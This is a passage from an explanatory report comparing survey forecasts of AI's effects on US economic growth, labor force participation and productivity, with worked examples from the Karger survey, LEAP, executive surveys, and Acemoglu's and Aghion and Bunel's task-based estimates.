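All four groups give nearly the same unconditional growth forecast for 2030. Their forecasts differ most for the late 2040s under rapid AI progress, when AI experts expect growth of 5.3 percent and economists expect 3.5 percent. Even the AI experts' median is far below the 18 or 30 percent growth in the most dramatic models, but the AI experts' answers vary widely, with about a quarter expecting growth of 10 percent or more. The middle half of the economists' answers lie between 3.0 and 4.5 percent.

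Individual economists are also less certain about a world with rapid progress. For growth in the late 2040s, the medians of their 10th and 90th percentiles are 0.4 and 5.0 percent unconditionally, and 1.0 and 7.0 percent under rapid progress. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' distributions for labor force participation in 2050 under rapid progress, about a seventh of the probability lay below 45 percent. If participation fell that far, tens of millions of people would have left the labor force. A government that prepares only for the median of 55 percent would be ignoring that risk.

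### The reasons they gave

Economists who expected capable AI to add only modestly to growth most often cited slow and uneven adoption. Many compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise measured productivity. Others pointed to shortages of energy, chips and data centers, or said that trade wars, climate change, an aging population and lower immigration could slow growth regardless of AI. Some thought that rapid AI progress could damage the economy through mass departures from work, social unrest or a catastrophe.

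On total factor productivity (TFP), many economists pointed to companies' enormous spending on AI infrastructure, which can raise labor productivity by more than TFP. Some expected productivity to follow a J-shaped path. Firms that adopt AI start by spending time and money on retraining and new procedures, which national accounts do not count as investment, so productivity seems weak at first and jumps later. Others expected a temporary boost like that of the late 1990s, when information technology added perhaps 0.65 percentage points a year to TFP growth.

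The economists' explanations show that the same rate of labor force participation could arise in very different worlds. Many expected AI to replace workers at first and new occupations to absorb them later. Some feared that people whose skills had lost their value would give up looking for work, while others imagined a society so rich that many people would choose leisure. A few said that longer lives might force people to retire later, which would raise participation. On wealth, economists usually argued that AI raises the income of those who own companies and other capital. Many expected governments to respond with taxes and transfers.

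The other groups gave similar reasons but emphasized different ones. Superforecasters relied on historical growth rates more than on anything else, and AI policy researchers were the most likely to mention a possible investment bubble. AI industry professionals cited diminishing returns from AI more often than economists did.

### High expected progress and ordinary growth

The economists think that at least moderate AI progress is more likely than not, yet their growth forecast of 2.5 percent is barely above the recent average of 2.4. To check whether these answers fit together, one can weight the scenario medians for 2030 by the average probabilities:

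0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5 percent

The result matches the unconditional forecast. The economists expect ordinary growth because they think the growth rate would be only 0.6 percentage points higher under moderate progress than under slow progress, and because they give a small probability to the rapid scenario, in which it would be 1.3 points higher than under slow progress.

The match is reassuring, but medians don't always combine this way. Suppose three economists all expect 2 percent growth unless progress is rapid. The first gives rapid progress a 60 percent chance and expects it to bring 3 percent growth. The second gives it a 10 percent chance and expects 8 percent growth. The third also gives it a 10 percent chance but expects only 3 percent growth. Their overall forecasts are 2.6, 2.6 and 2.1 percent, so the median is 2.6. But their average probability of rapid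 progress is 27 percent and their median growth forecast for it is 3 percent, and combining the two gives 2.3 percent. The survey has a similar mismatch for the late 2040s, where the AI experts' scenario medians and average probabilities give 3.7 percent, while their unconditional median is 3.0.

The economists' forecast of 2.5 percent growth is also higher than the roughly 2.0 percent that official and private forecasters expected for 2025–2029 when the survey ran. The economists expect about that lower rate if AI progress is slow. Their TFP forecasts are about 0.4 points above CBO's in both periods. For the late 2040s, their growth forecast exceeds the two available baselines by 0.9 and 1.2 points, but AI can explain only part of that gap, because they expect 2.0 percent growth even if AI progress is slow.

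Timing explains some of the remaining puzzle. The 2030 forecast covers 2025–2029, before the AI in the scenarios has to exist, and the first of those years was over, or nearly over, when respondents answered. For rapid progress, the economists forecast average growth of 3.3 percent over the five years. If growth is 2.3 percent in both 2025 and 2026, reaching that average requires about 4.0 percent a year from 2027 to 2029, which would be a marked acceleration.

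Slow adoption, the reason economists gave most often, supports their 2030 forecast much better than their 2050 forecast. By the late 2040s, AI that matches the rapid scenario would have existed for about 15 years, and firms would have had time to build power plants, buy robots and reorganize. Yet the economists' median forecast for that period is 3.5 percent, just 0.2 points higher than for the late 2020s. If slow adoption were the main thing holding growth back, AI's effect should increase by more than that as adoption catches up. Economists who expect a temporary boost can explain the later forecast, since much of the boost could be over by 2045. So can those who expect shrinking work hours or other obstacles to offset much of the gain.

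### The ten million jobs

News reports and commentary about the survey often mention 10 million lost jobs. None of the respondents forecast this number. Karger and colleagues calculated it from the participation forecasts for 2050, as follows:

1. Participation was 62 percent in February 2026. Under rapid progress the economists' median for 2050 is 55.0 percent, a drop of 7 points.
2. Under slow progress their median is 59.2 percent, a drop of 2.8 points. The researchers treat this part of the decline as the result of aging and other causes unrelated to AI.
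3. The remaining 4.2 points, or 60 percent of the decline, are the part they attribute to AI.
4. About 270 million Americans are 16 or older and neither in the armed forces nor in institutions such as prisons. Multiplying 270 million by 4.2 percent gives 11.3 million, which the researchers round down to 10 million.

They warn that the calculation is imprecise. The population in 2050 is uncertain and will probably be larger, which would raise the calculated number of people too. AI may push some people out of the labor force even under slow progress. As with the growth forecasts, the gap between the scenarios may not be due to AI alone.

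The figure also depends on which forecasts are used. Half of the economists' forecasts of participation under rapid progress lie between 50 and 60 percent. If the slow-progress forecast is held at 59.2 percent, a rate of 50 percent implies a loss of 25 million people, and a rate of 60 percent implies no loss. The economists' unweighted median for rapid progress was 58 percent, which would imply a loss of about 3 million. CBO projects participation of 62.1 percent for the late 2040s, well above the economists' slow-progress forecast, and a drop from that rate to 55 percent is about 19 million people. Either the economists are more pessimistic than CBO about aging, or they expect even slow AI progress to reduce participation.

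The calculation counts people who leave the labor force, not lost jobs, and some of those people would leave because they could afford to. It omits people who lose a job and keep looking for one. The economists' median forecasts for unemployment in 2050 are 5 percent under slow progress and 6 percent under rapid progress, and including the unemployed raises the gap in employment between the two scenarios to about 12 million.

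### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

Forecasters could disagree about growth because they have different expectations of AI itself or because they expect the same AI to have different economic effects. Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that the first reason matters much more, writing in a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In his view, forecasters differ mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about its present effects, how quickly it will spread or how well it can replace human services.

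The published forecasts partly support him. Cunningham (2025) points out in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* that most academic forecasts in effect assume AI will not improve, and he names those of Acemoglu and of the French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. The models that predict explosive growth assume that AI will eventually do all work. In Epoch's model, for instance, full automation arrives in 2034, by which time world output has grown tenfold. Someone who replaced Acemoglu's assumptions about AI with Epoch's would have to expect far more growth, whatever they thought about economics.

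But forecasters can disagree widely even when they assume AI with similar capabilities. Acemoglu's estimate, on Cunningham's own list, is 0.07 percentage points a year, and Aghion and Bunel's lowest is 0.68, about ten times as much. Both estimates are based on existing AI and use the same kind of calculation. They differ because Aghion and Bunel interpret the empirical studies differently than Acemoglu does.

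Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, are harder to interpret. Cunningham reports that its users expect rapid progress in AI but only gradual changes in the economy. They may doubt that capable AI will have large effects. Cunningham suggests they may instead be unsure when such AI will arrive, and averaging over many possible dates produces a smooth curve. An unconditional forecast alone cannot show which explanation is right. Karger and colleagues could try to separate the two explanations because they asked for both the probability of each scenario and forecasts conditional on it.

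#### How the variance decomposition works

If *Y* is growth and *S* is the scenario, the law of total variance states that

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *S*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *S*])

where E means the average and the vertical bar means "given". The first term is the average spread of growth within a scenario. The second is the spread between the scenarios' average growth rates. Applying the same law to forecasters, with *I* for a forecaster picked at random, splits each term in two:

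Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *S*, *I*)] + E[Var(E[*Y* | *S*, *I*] | *S*)] + E[Var(E[*Y* | *S*] | *I*)] + Var(E[E[*Y* | *S*] | *I*])

The four terms are each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario, disagreement between people about that growth, each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen, and disagreement between people about how likely the scenarios are. Karger and colleagues used only two scenarios for this calculation, rapid progress and everything else.

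Two invented forecasters, Elena and Felix, show what the terms measure. Suppose first that they disagree only about how likely rapid AI progress is. Elena gives it a 50 percent chance and Felix 10 percent. Both expect growth to average 6 percent if progress is rapid and 2 percent otherwise, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point in either case.

- The variance within each scenario is 1² = 1 for both of them.
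- They agree about growth in each scenario, so the second term is zero.
- Uncertainty about the scenario contributes *p*(1 − *p*) × 4² for a person who gives rapid progress probability *p*. That is 4.00 for Elena and 1.44 for Felix, with an average of 2.72.
- Elena's overall expectation is 4.0 percent and Felix's is 2.4. Each is 0.8 points from the midpoint, which gives a variance of 0.8² = 0.64.

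Now suppose that they disagree only about economics. Both give rapid progress a 30 percent chance and expect 2 percent growth without it. With rapid progress, Elena expects 8 percent growth and Felix expects 4. Each is 2 points from their average of 6, so the variance between them in that scenario is 4. Multiplied by the scenario's 30 percent chance, this contributes 1.2. Uncertainty about the scenario contributes 0.3 × 0.7 × 4² = 3.36. The last term is zero because they agree on the probabilities.

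| Source of variance | Elena and Felix disagree about AI | Elena and Felix disagree about economics | Economists in the survey, GDP growth to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 23% | 18% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0% | 22% | 16.1% |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 62% | 60% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the scenario's probability | 15% | 0% | 0.3% |

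Most of the variance in the survey's growth forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario for AI progress. Disagreement among economists accounts for 16.4 percent, and nearly all of it concerns growth within a scenario. The pattern is the same for the late 2040s, when uncertainty within scenarios accounts for 75.3 percent of the variance, disagreement within scenarios for 19.4 percent, uncertainty about which scenario will occur for 5.0 percent, and disagreement about which will occur for 0.3 percent. For labor force participation in 2050, disagreement within scenarios rises to 39.7 percent of the variance among economists and 62 percent among AI experts.

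The last two rows of the table are easy to confuse. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* quotes a thread about the study that attributes 5.2 percent of the variance to disagreement about AI capabilities. But that figure is the sum of 4.9 and 0.3, and the 4.9 comes from each economist's own uncertainty about AI, which would exist even if they all gave identical probabilities.

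#### What the decomposition shows against Cunningham

The researchers think economists disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy. Other results from the survey support part of this. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability had only slightly higher growth forecasts than the rest, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily. In a related panel survey in February 2026, the median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, twice the median in the main survey. Yet the median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5 percent in both surveys, and the one for 2050 was 3.0 percent in the panel survey, compared with 2.5 percent in the main survey.

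However, much of the disagreement within scenarios has little to do with highly capable AI. Of the 16.1 percent, only 5.6 percentage points come from the rapid scenario, and 10.5 come from forecasts for slow or moderate progress. Economists disagree more about rapid progress: their average forecasts have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points in that scenario and 0.5 otherwise. But they consider rapid progress unlikely, so it counts for less in the total. The disagreement in the slow and moderate scenarios may reflect different views about trade, immigration or aging, which would produce different growth forecasts even without AI.

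Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also hides disagreement about AI. The economists differ more about the probability of slow progress than of rapid progress, but the calculation counts the effect of their disagreement about slow progress as disagreement within a scenario. This effect is probably modest, because growth is only about 0.6 points higher under moderate than under slow progress. It contributes about 2 percent of the variance, by a rough calculation from the spread of the answers. Moving it to the last row would raise that row from 0.3 to a little over 2 percent, still far below the 14 percent that would remain within scenarios.

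The most important limitation is that the last row can be tiny even if the economists disagree substantially about how fast AI will progress, as long as they agree that the speed won't affect growth much. Disagreement about probabilities affects growth forecasts only if the scenarios lead to different growth rates, and its contribution to the variance increases with the square of the difference. In the first example, Elena and Felix gave rapid progress probabilities of 50 and 10 percent, and both expected 4 points more growth under it. If they expected only 1 point more, their disagreement about AI would account for 3 percent of the variance instead of 15, even with the same probabilities. The published shares imply that the economists expect an average difference of about 1 point.

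Cunningham compared forecasts that differ by up to 30 percentage points. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their survey includes few people with such extreme expectations. When they pooled the distributions, they also capped growth at 10 percent, which limited the remaining extreme views. They dropped respondents whose answers did not fit the bell curves, which can exclude people who see a small chance of an enormous boom. The probability of rapid AI matters far more for people who expect it to raise growth to 20 percent than for the economists in this sample.

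Because "rapid" is open-ended, economists can picture different AI under that label. If their growth forecasts differ for this reason, the calculation counts a disagreement about AI as one about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect is limited, because most people who departed from the descriptions seem to have done so in the same way. Their reasoning applies better to differences in which abilities people imagined than to differences in how far they imagined AI going beyond the description.

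The survey is therefore good evidence against Cunningham's claim as a description of these economists, because most of their disagreement about growth would remain even if they all agreed on how likely the rapid scenario was. The survey is much weaker evidence about the dispute between academic economists and people who expect explosive growth. Hardly any people who expect explosive growth answered it, and the two groups may mean different kinds of AI when they use the same words.

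### Policy

The groups differ more about policy than about the economy. Of six proposals, economists most often supported retraining for workers in industries at high risk of automation (71.8 percent), and then more generous unemployment insurance (62.3 percent). A universal basic income of $1,000 a month was supported by 37.4 percent of economists and 47.9 percent of the public. The widest gap was over a federal guarantee of a job paying at least $15 an hour, which 13.7 percent of economists and 57.1 percent of the public supported. Economists opposed the guarantee although they expected it to raise participation more than any other proposal, so their objections must concern something else, such as its cost or the usefulness of the jobs. The public's forecasts do not explain the gap either, because the public is no more pessimistic about employment than the economists are.

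## Other surveys of economists, executives and forecasters

Karger and colleagues asked for growth rates and percentages under stated scenarios. In most other surveys, respondents answer simpler questions: economists say whether they agree with a statement about AI, professional forecasters predict next year's GDP, or executives assess their own companies' prospects. The same beliefs can look bold or cautious depending on the question.

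### Panels that ask economists whether they agree

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school regularly polls panels of prominent American and European economists. In late 2025 it asked them whether the use of AI would bring a "substantial increase" in the growth rate of real income per person in the United States and Western Europe over the next ten years. In the Clark Center's *AI and Growth*, which weights answers by each economist's confidence, 46 percent of the US panel agreed or strongly agreed, 47 percent were uncertain and 8 percent disagreed. The corresponding shares of the European panel were 44, 50 and 6 percent.

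These votes don't show how much faster the economists expect incomes to grow. The Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* page defines a substantial effect as one that makes "a difference that matters for the behavior involved", which gives no threshold for economic growth. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, agreed with the statement because he thought AI would more likely than not add at least half a percentage point to productivity growth, but an economist who expected it to add 5 points would also have agreed.

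To turn the votes into a growth rate, one has to assume a threshold for "substantial" and decide what the uncertain economists believe. Suppose that the US panelists' estimates of AI's effect follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points a year. The average estimate then depends on the assumptions as follows:

| Threshold for "substantial" | Uncertain economists all expect less than the threshold | Uncertain economists left out |
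|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points a year | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| 1 point a year | 0.95 | 1.5 |

The same votes are compatible with averages that differ by a factor of three. Economists have used a similar method since the 1970s to turn households' answers about rising prices into expected inflation rates. For inflation, they can estimate the threshold by comparing years of answers with the actual rates, but no such record exists for AI.

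An answer of "uncertain" is hard to interpret, because the economist may expect an effect close to the threshold or may think that AI could do almost anything. Aaron Edlin of Berkeley meant the second. He wrote that AI might raise productivity, lower it by leaving people less educated, or itself get worse by training on junk that other AI systems produced.

The Financial Times polled 94 economists in Asia, the United States and Europe and published the results in October 2026. Of these, 54 percent expected many or almost all G20 economies to gain significantly in growth and productivity from AI over the next decade, according to *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The question combined the size of the gains with how widely they would spread, so an economist who thought AI would double growth in the United States and China but do little elsewhere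 would be among the other 46 percent, along with those who expected nothing from AI. Most respondents did not expect lasting mass unemployment.

A single adjective can greatly change a survey result. In a survey by the National Association for Business Economics (NABE), 73 percent of panelists expected AI to boost productivity within the year, but only 13 percent expected a significant boost, according to CFO Dive.

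### Professional forecasters and the risks of AI spending

The Philadelphia Fed's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters collects numerical forecasts that can be checked against later data. The respondents work mostly at banks, consultancies and universities. They forecast the whole economy, so their forecasts include any effect they expect from AI but don't show it separately.

Once a year, in the first-quarter survey, they also forecast average GDP and productivity growth over the next ten years. In the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the median forecast for GDP growth was 2.1 percent a year, the same as a year earlier, but the median for productivity growth had risen from 1.6 to 1.8 percent. The difference between the two medians suggests that the forecasters expected the amount of work to grow by about 0.3 percent a year, down from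 about 0.5 percent. AI may be the reason for the extra 0.2 points of productivity growth, but the published results don't include the forecasters' reasons. The earlier 1.6 percent may also have included some effect of AI, so the revision does not measure the total effect that the forecasters expect.

The same survey can be compared with Karger and colleagues' because it took place in late February and early March 2026, just as theirs was ending. The professional forecasters expected unemployment of 4.4 percent in 2029, while the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected 5 percent in 2030. The gap may simply reflect differences between the two groups. But the economists had also read detailed descriptions of AI doing people's jobs before they answered, which may have made job losses seem more likely to them. Only an experiment that gave the same people different questionnaires could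 separate the two explanations.

By the third quarter, the professional forecasters had become slightly more optimistic. The Philadelphia Fed reports that they expected unemployment of 4.2 to 4.3 percent in each year through 2029. This is almost exactly their 4.25 percent estimate of the natural rate, the unemployment rate they would expect when the economy is in balance. They put the chance that GDP would shrink at 13 percent for the third quarter and at 20 to 22 percent for each of the next four quarters. Chinn (2026), in *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth*, writes that the following survey showed continued growth with a low probability of a decline.

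The FT-Booth survey, which the Financial Times runs with the Clark Center, gave a similar forecast in December 2026 and also asked macroeconomists what would cause the next recession. According to Econbrowser, they named a collapse in AI-related spending as the likely cause. They don't necessarily expect such a collapse soon, because the question assumed there would be a recession and the most common answer about when it would start was 2029 or later. That category covers every year after 2028, so people with no particular date in mind would tend to choose it.

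A fall in AI spending would also be hard to distinguish from a stock market crash. Econbrowser notes that technology companies make up a third to a half of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The companies that run the largest data centers plan to invest $500 billion more than they did in 2026, if investors remain willing to finance them. Other surveys found similar concerns. In January, the World Economic Forum's *Chief Economists Perceive Relative Resilience but Remain Concerned about Asset Prices, Debt* (2026) reported that 52 percent of chief economists expected AI-related stocks to fall and 40 percent expected them to rise. NABE's *Economic Policy Survey* (2026), which 151 business economists answered in September, describes them as optimistic that AI could raise productivity but paying more attention to the financial risks of building AI infrastructure.

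AI can therefore affect a short-range forecast through construction spending as well as through productivity. Building data centers adds to GDP during construction, whether or not anyone later uses them productively. A forecaster may predict strong growth for 2027 because of this spending and still expect AI to do little for productivity over the following decade.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

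The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions the same AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. The Forecasting Research Institute, one of the organizations behind the study by Karger and colleagues, runs it. In February 2026 the panel answered a shortened version of that study's survey. The 231 experts included 54 economists and 51 computer scientists, a group that the main survey did not have. Karger and colleagues published the medians, in percent:

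| | Economists, main survey | Economists, LEAP | AI experts, LEAP | Computer scientists, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of rapid progress | 10 | 20 | 23 | 15 |
| GDP growth to 2030, unconditional | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| GDP growth to 2030, rapid progress | 3.3 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| GDP growth to 2050, rapid progress | 3.5 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Participation in 2050, unconditional | 58.3 | 60.0 | 59.0 | 59.3 |
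| Participation in 2050, rapid progress | 55.0 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 50.0 |

The panel's economists gave rapid progress a higher probability, but this did not raise their growth forecast for 2030 because they expected the speed of progress to have little effect on growth by then. They forecast growth of 2.3 percent under slow progress and 3.0 percent under rapid progress, so moving 10 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid raises expected growth by only 0.07 points (0.1 × 0.7). News about AI would change their growth forecasts much only if it changed their view of AI's economic effects, not just of how fast it will progress.

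Karger and colleagues suggest that the panel considered rapid progress more likely because its organizers recruited people differently and because its members all answered in February or early March, whereas some people had answered the main survey as early as October. The computer scientists expected much larger effects if progress is rapid. A quarter of them forecast labor force participation of 30 percent or less in 2050, about half today's rate.

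The panel's first scenario question asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, but the first report on the results presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. Someone who was certain of moderate progress, but thought that a fifth of the panel would call it rapid, would have answered 20 percent for rapid progress. After readers pointed out the mistake, the Forecasting Research Institute added a correction to the report and to *Introducing LEAP*.

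A panel like LEAP is most useful when it repeats its questions, because a change in the results then shows that people have changed their minds. LEAP has mostly asked new questions. It did not repeat a question from its first wave until its eighth, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. That question was about AI's overall impact on society by 2040, not growth or jobs.

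The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, did ask about growth, but for groups of countries instead of the United States. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5 percent a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2 percent over the past two decades. The median expert also saw a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10 percent. In February the median forecast for the United States had also been 5 percent, so there is no sign that expectations changed much in between. For emerging and developing economies, which grew by 4.4 percent in 2025, the median under rapid progress was close to 6 percent, about their average in the 2000s. Some respondents argued that AI and robots could bring manufacturing back to rich countries and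 take away the factory jobs through which poorer countries have developed.

The same wave included a question about benefits that GDP mostly leaves out. The median expert estimated that US chatbot users would have to receive an average of about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026. If a user pays $20 a month for a service that is worth $450 to them, GDP includes only the $20. Heavy users raise the average a great deal, so the typical user's figure is probably much lower. Even so, an accurate growth forecast could miss much of what people gain from AI. The forecasters still expected average life satisfaction worldwide, now 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, to stay close to that level even if AI progresses rapidly.

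### Executives and employees

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked executives what their companies would do with AI. They argue that nobody knows enough to predict AI's effects in every part of the economy, but that senior executives probably have informed views about their own firms. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, with the help of central banks.

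About 69 percent of the firms used AI, but around nine in ten executives said it had had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or a little under 0.5 percent a year. They also expected it to raise output by 0.8 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent, which is consistent with the productivity figure because it implies about 1.5 percent more output per employee. Nearly half of the expected productivity gain therefore comes from employing fewer people. American executives were more optimistic and expected a productivity gain of 2.25 percent over three years, or about 0.7 percent a year.

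Employees expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5 percent. Yotzov and colleagues call the difference between this and the executives' forecast an expectations gap, although they surveyed employees only in the United States, while the executives' figure is an average of four countries. Employees may not know their employers' plans, and executives may overestimate how many people AI will let them do without.

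Surveys that count the firms planning to hire or cut staff can give a different impression from surveys that average the size of the changes. CFO Dive reports that 69 percent of chief executives told the consultancy EY-Parthenon that they would maintain or increase hiring as they invested in AI, while 24 percent expected staff cuts. These answers are compatible with a fall in total employment. For example, if all firms are the same size, and 24 percent of them cut 5 percent of their staff while the rest grow by an average of 0.65 percent, total employment falls by 0.7 percent.

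Adding up the executives' answers would not give a forecast for the economy, even if every executive were right about their own firm, partly because Yotzov and colleagues measure productivity as sales per employee. If a company replaces its call center with a service from an AI vendor, its sales per employee rise even if the vendor charges as much as the staff cost. GDP statistics avoid this problem by counting a company's sales minus what it buys from other businesses.

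Firms can also gain at each other's expense. Suppose two delivery companies each have sales of 100, and one correctly expects AI to help it take 10 in sales from the other. If the second company expects no change, the average forecast is a 5 percent gain, but total sales stay the same.

The survey can miss some of AI's effects because they occur between firms. Suppose two firms have 100 workers each, and one produces 100 per worker while the other produces 200. If 20 workers move to the more productive firm and output per worker stays the same at both, average output per worker rises from 150 to 160, almost 7 percent. Both executives could truthfully report no change in productivity. The survey also can't include companies that don't exist yet, which may account for much of the new employment.

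The job losses are just as hard to scale up. Yotzov and colleagues equate the 0.7 percent decline with about 1.75 million fewer jobs in the four countries by 2028. This implies a total of 250 million jobs, roughly everyone employed there, including people who work for governments rather than the kind of firm surveyed. The decline also would not necessarily leave 1.75 million people out of work. If AI makes some products cheaper, customers have more money to spend on others, and the firms that sell those may hire. An executive forecasting for a single firm can take wages, prices and demand in the rest of the economy as given, but AI could change all three.

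## Estimating productivity gains from the share of tasks AI can do

Task-based models produce a forecast for the whole economy, which answers from individual firms don't provide. In these models, everything an economy produces results from many tasks, such as reviewing a contract or wiring a house. Economists estimate how much AI will reduce the cost of each task and combine the savings into one figure. Acemoglu (2024) used this method in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* and estimated that AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP) by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024) used the same formula in *AI and Growth* and got 6.8 percent.

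### Tasks, labor and capital

In the model, either labor or capital (machines and software) does each task, whichever is cheaper. The cost of doing a task once is the worker's hourly wage or the machine's hourly rental cost, divided by the number of times that worker or machine can do the task in an hour. AI shifts a task from labor to capital when it makes capital cheaper for that task.

For example, handling a claim at a hypothetical insurance company involves four tasks, and a machine already stores the records because it is cheaper than a clerk.

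| Task | Cost if a person does it | Cost by machine, before AI | Cost by machine, with AI | Saving from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing records | $40 | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| Reading the claim form | $20 | $30 | $12 | $8 |
| Checking the policy | $20 | $60 | $19 | $1 |
| Inspecting the damage | $50 | $500 | $400 | $0 |

Before AI, a claim costs the company $100, of which $10 goes to the machine and $90 to people. With AI, the company automates the reading and the checking, and the cost falls to $91. Each task previously cost $20, but automating the reading saves $8 and automating the checking saves only $1. The number of tasks that AI takes over is therefore a poor guide to productivity gains. Acemoglu makes this point in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), where he says that even widespread automation adds little if machines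 are only slightly cheaper than people, or if the cost of integrating them uses up the savings.

AI can also raise productivity without replacing anyone. If it helped the inspector finish in 10 percent less time, the company would save another $5. Acemoglu counts both automation and this kind of help, which economists call augmentation. He leaves out the possibility that AI might make machines better at tasks they already do, or that it might create new tasks.

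### Why a saving counts in proportion to spending

The insurer's costs fell by 9 percent. Reading forms accounted for 20 percent of spending and became 40 percent cheaper, which saved 8 percent of the total (0.20 × 0.40). Checking policies also accounted for 20 percent and became 5 percent cheaper, which saved 1 percent (0.20 × 0.05).

Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, extends this arithmetic to a whole economy. It states that a small productivity gain in one activity raises total productivity by the gain times that activity's share of the economy. To derive it, let *y*ᵢ be the amount of task *i* that the economy performs and *p*ᵢ the task's price. Total output is the value of all the tasks:

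*Y* = Σ *p*ᵢ*y*ᵢ

Now suppose that AI lets the same workers and machines perform a fraction πᵢ more of each task. At unchanged prices, output rises by

Δ*Y* = Σ *p*ᵢ*y*ᵢπᵢ

Dividing by *Y* gives the percentage gain:

Δ*Y* / *Y* = Σ *s*ᵢπᵢ, where *s*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / *Y*

Here *s*ᵢ is the share of total spending that goes to task *i*. Since the economy uses as much labor and capital as before, the whole gain is a gain in TFP.

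Spending is the right weight because it measures how much labor and capital a task takes up. If the economy spends $5 of every $100 on a task, making it 10 percent cheaper frees 50 cents' worth of workers and machines for other work. In a competitive economy, firms pay workers and machine owners what their contribution is worth, so the freed workers and machines add about 50 cents of output elsewhere. Making a $1 task 10 percent cheaper frees only 10 cents' worth, however essential the task is. This assumes that the freed workers and machines are used elsewhere. If the insurer's former clerks stay unemployed, the economy loses the output they would have produced in other jobs.

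The derivation also ignores that prices change and people move between tasks as AI spreads. This hardly matters for small gains. Competition has already placed workers where they are most valuable, so moving a few of them between tasks adds about as much output as it removes. Large gains change the spending shares, which makes the formula unreliable, but the error is still modest for gains of a few percent. In an example from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the formula gives a TFP gain of about 3.2 percent, compared with 2.9 percent in the full model.

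Whether AI automates a task or augments the person doing it makes no difference to TFP. A 40 percent saving on claim forms raises TFP by the same amount whether software reads the forms alone or helps a clerk read them faster. The distinction does matter for wages and the labor share.

### The formula and the two estimates

Nobody has measured AI's effect on every task, so economists use averages:

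TFP gain = share of exposed tasks × share of those profitable to automate × labor cost saving × labor share of cost

An exposed task is one that AI could do or speed up by a stated amount, whether or not anyone uses AI for it. Multiplying the exposed share by the profitable share gives the fraction of the economy in which firms use AI. The formula includes the labor share because the experiments measure how much working time AI saves, and wages are only part of a task's cost. If a task costs $100, of which $53.50 is wages, saving 27 percent of the labor saves about $14.45.

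Acemoglu estimates that exposed tasks account for 20 percent of the US economy and that firms can profitably use AI for 23 percent of them within ten years. He takes the 27 percent labor saving from two experiments and the labor share of 53.5 percent from national accounts:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent

Aghion and Bunel take their inputs from a wider set of studies:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 6.8 percent

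The table follows $1,000 of output through both calculations.

| Per $1,000 of output | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on exposed tasks | $200 | $600 |
| Spending on tasks where AI is profitable | $46 | $300 |
| Labor costs within those tasks | $24.61 | $171 |
| Labor costs that AI saves | $6.64 | $68.40 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

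Both are estimates of a level effect, because the savings stop growing once firms have adopted AI wherever it pays.

The two versions of Acemoglu's paper give slightly different figures. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes the abstract of the April 2024 draft, in which the gain is 0.71 percent. A labor share of 57 percent reproduces that figure. Aghion and Bunel say they took their 57 percent from Acemoglu, evidently from the draft, so the two papers do not really disagree about the labor share.

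### Which inputs account for the gap

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, lists the two papers' inputs side by side and lets readers enter their own. Swapping one input at a time between the papers shows how much each input affects the estimate.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's gain with the other paper's input | Aghion and Bunel's gain with the other paper's input | Share of the gap |
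|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% | 2.3% | 47% |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Labor cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 17% |
| Labor share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% | 6.4% | 3% |

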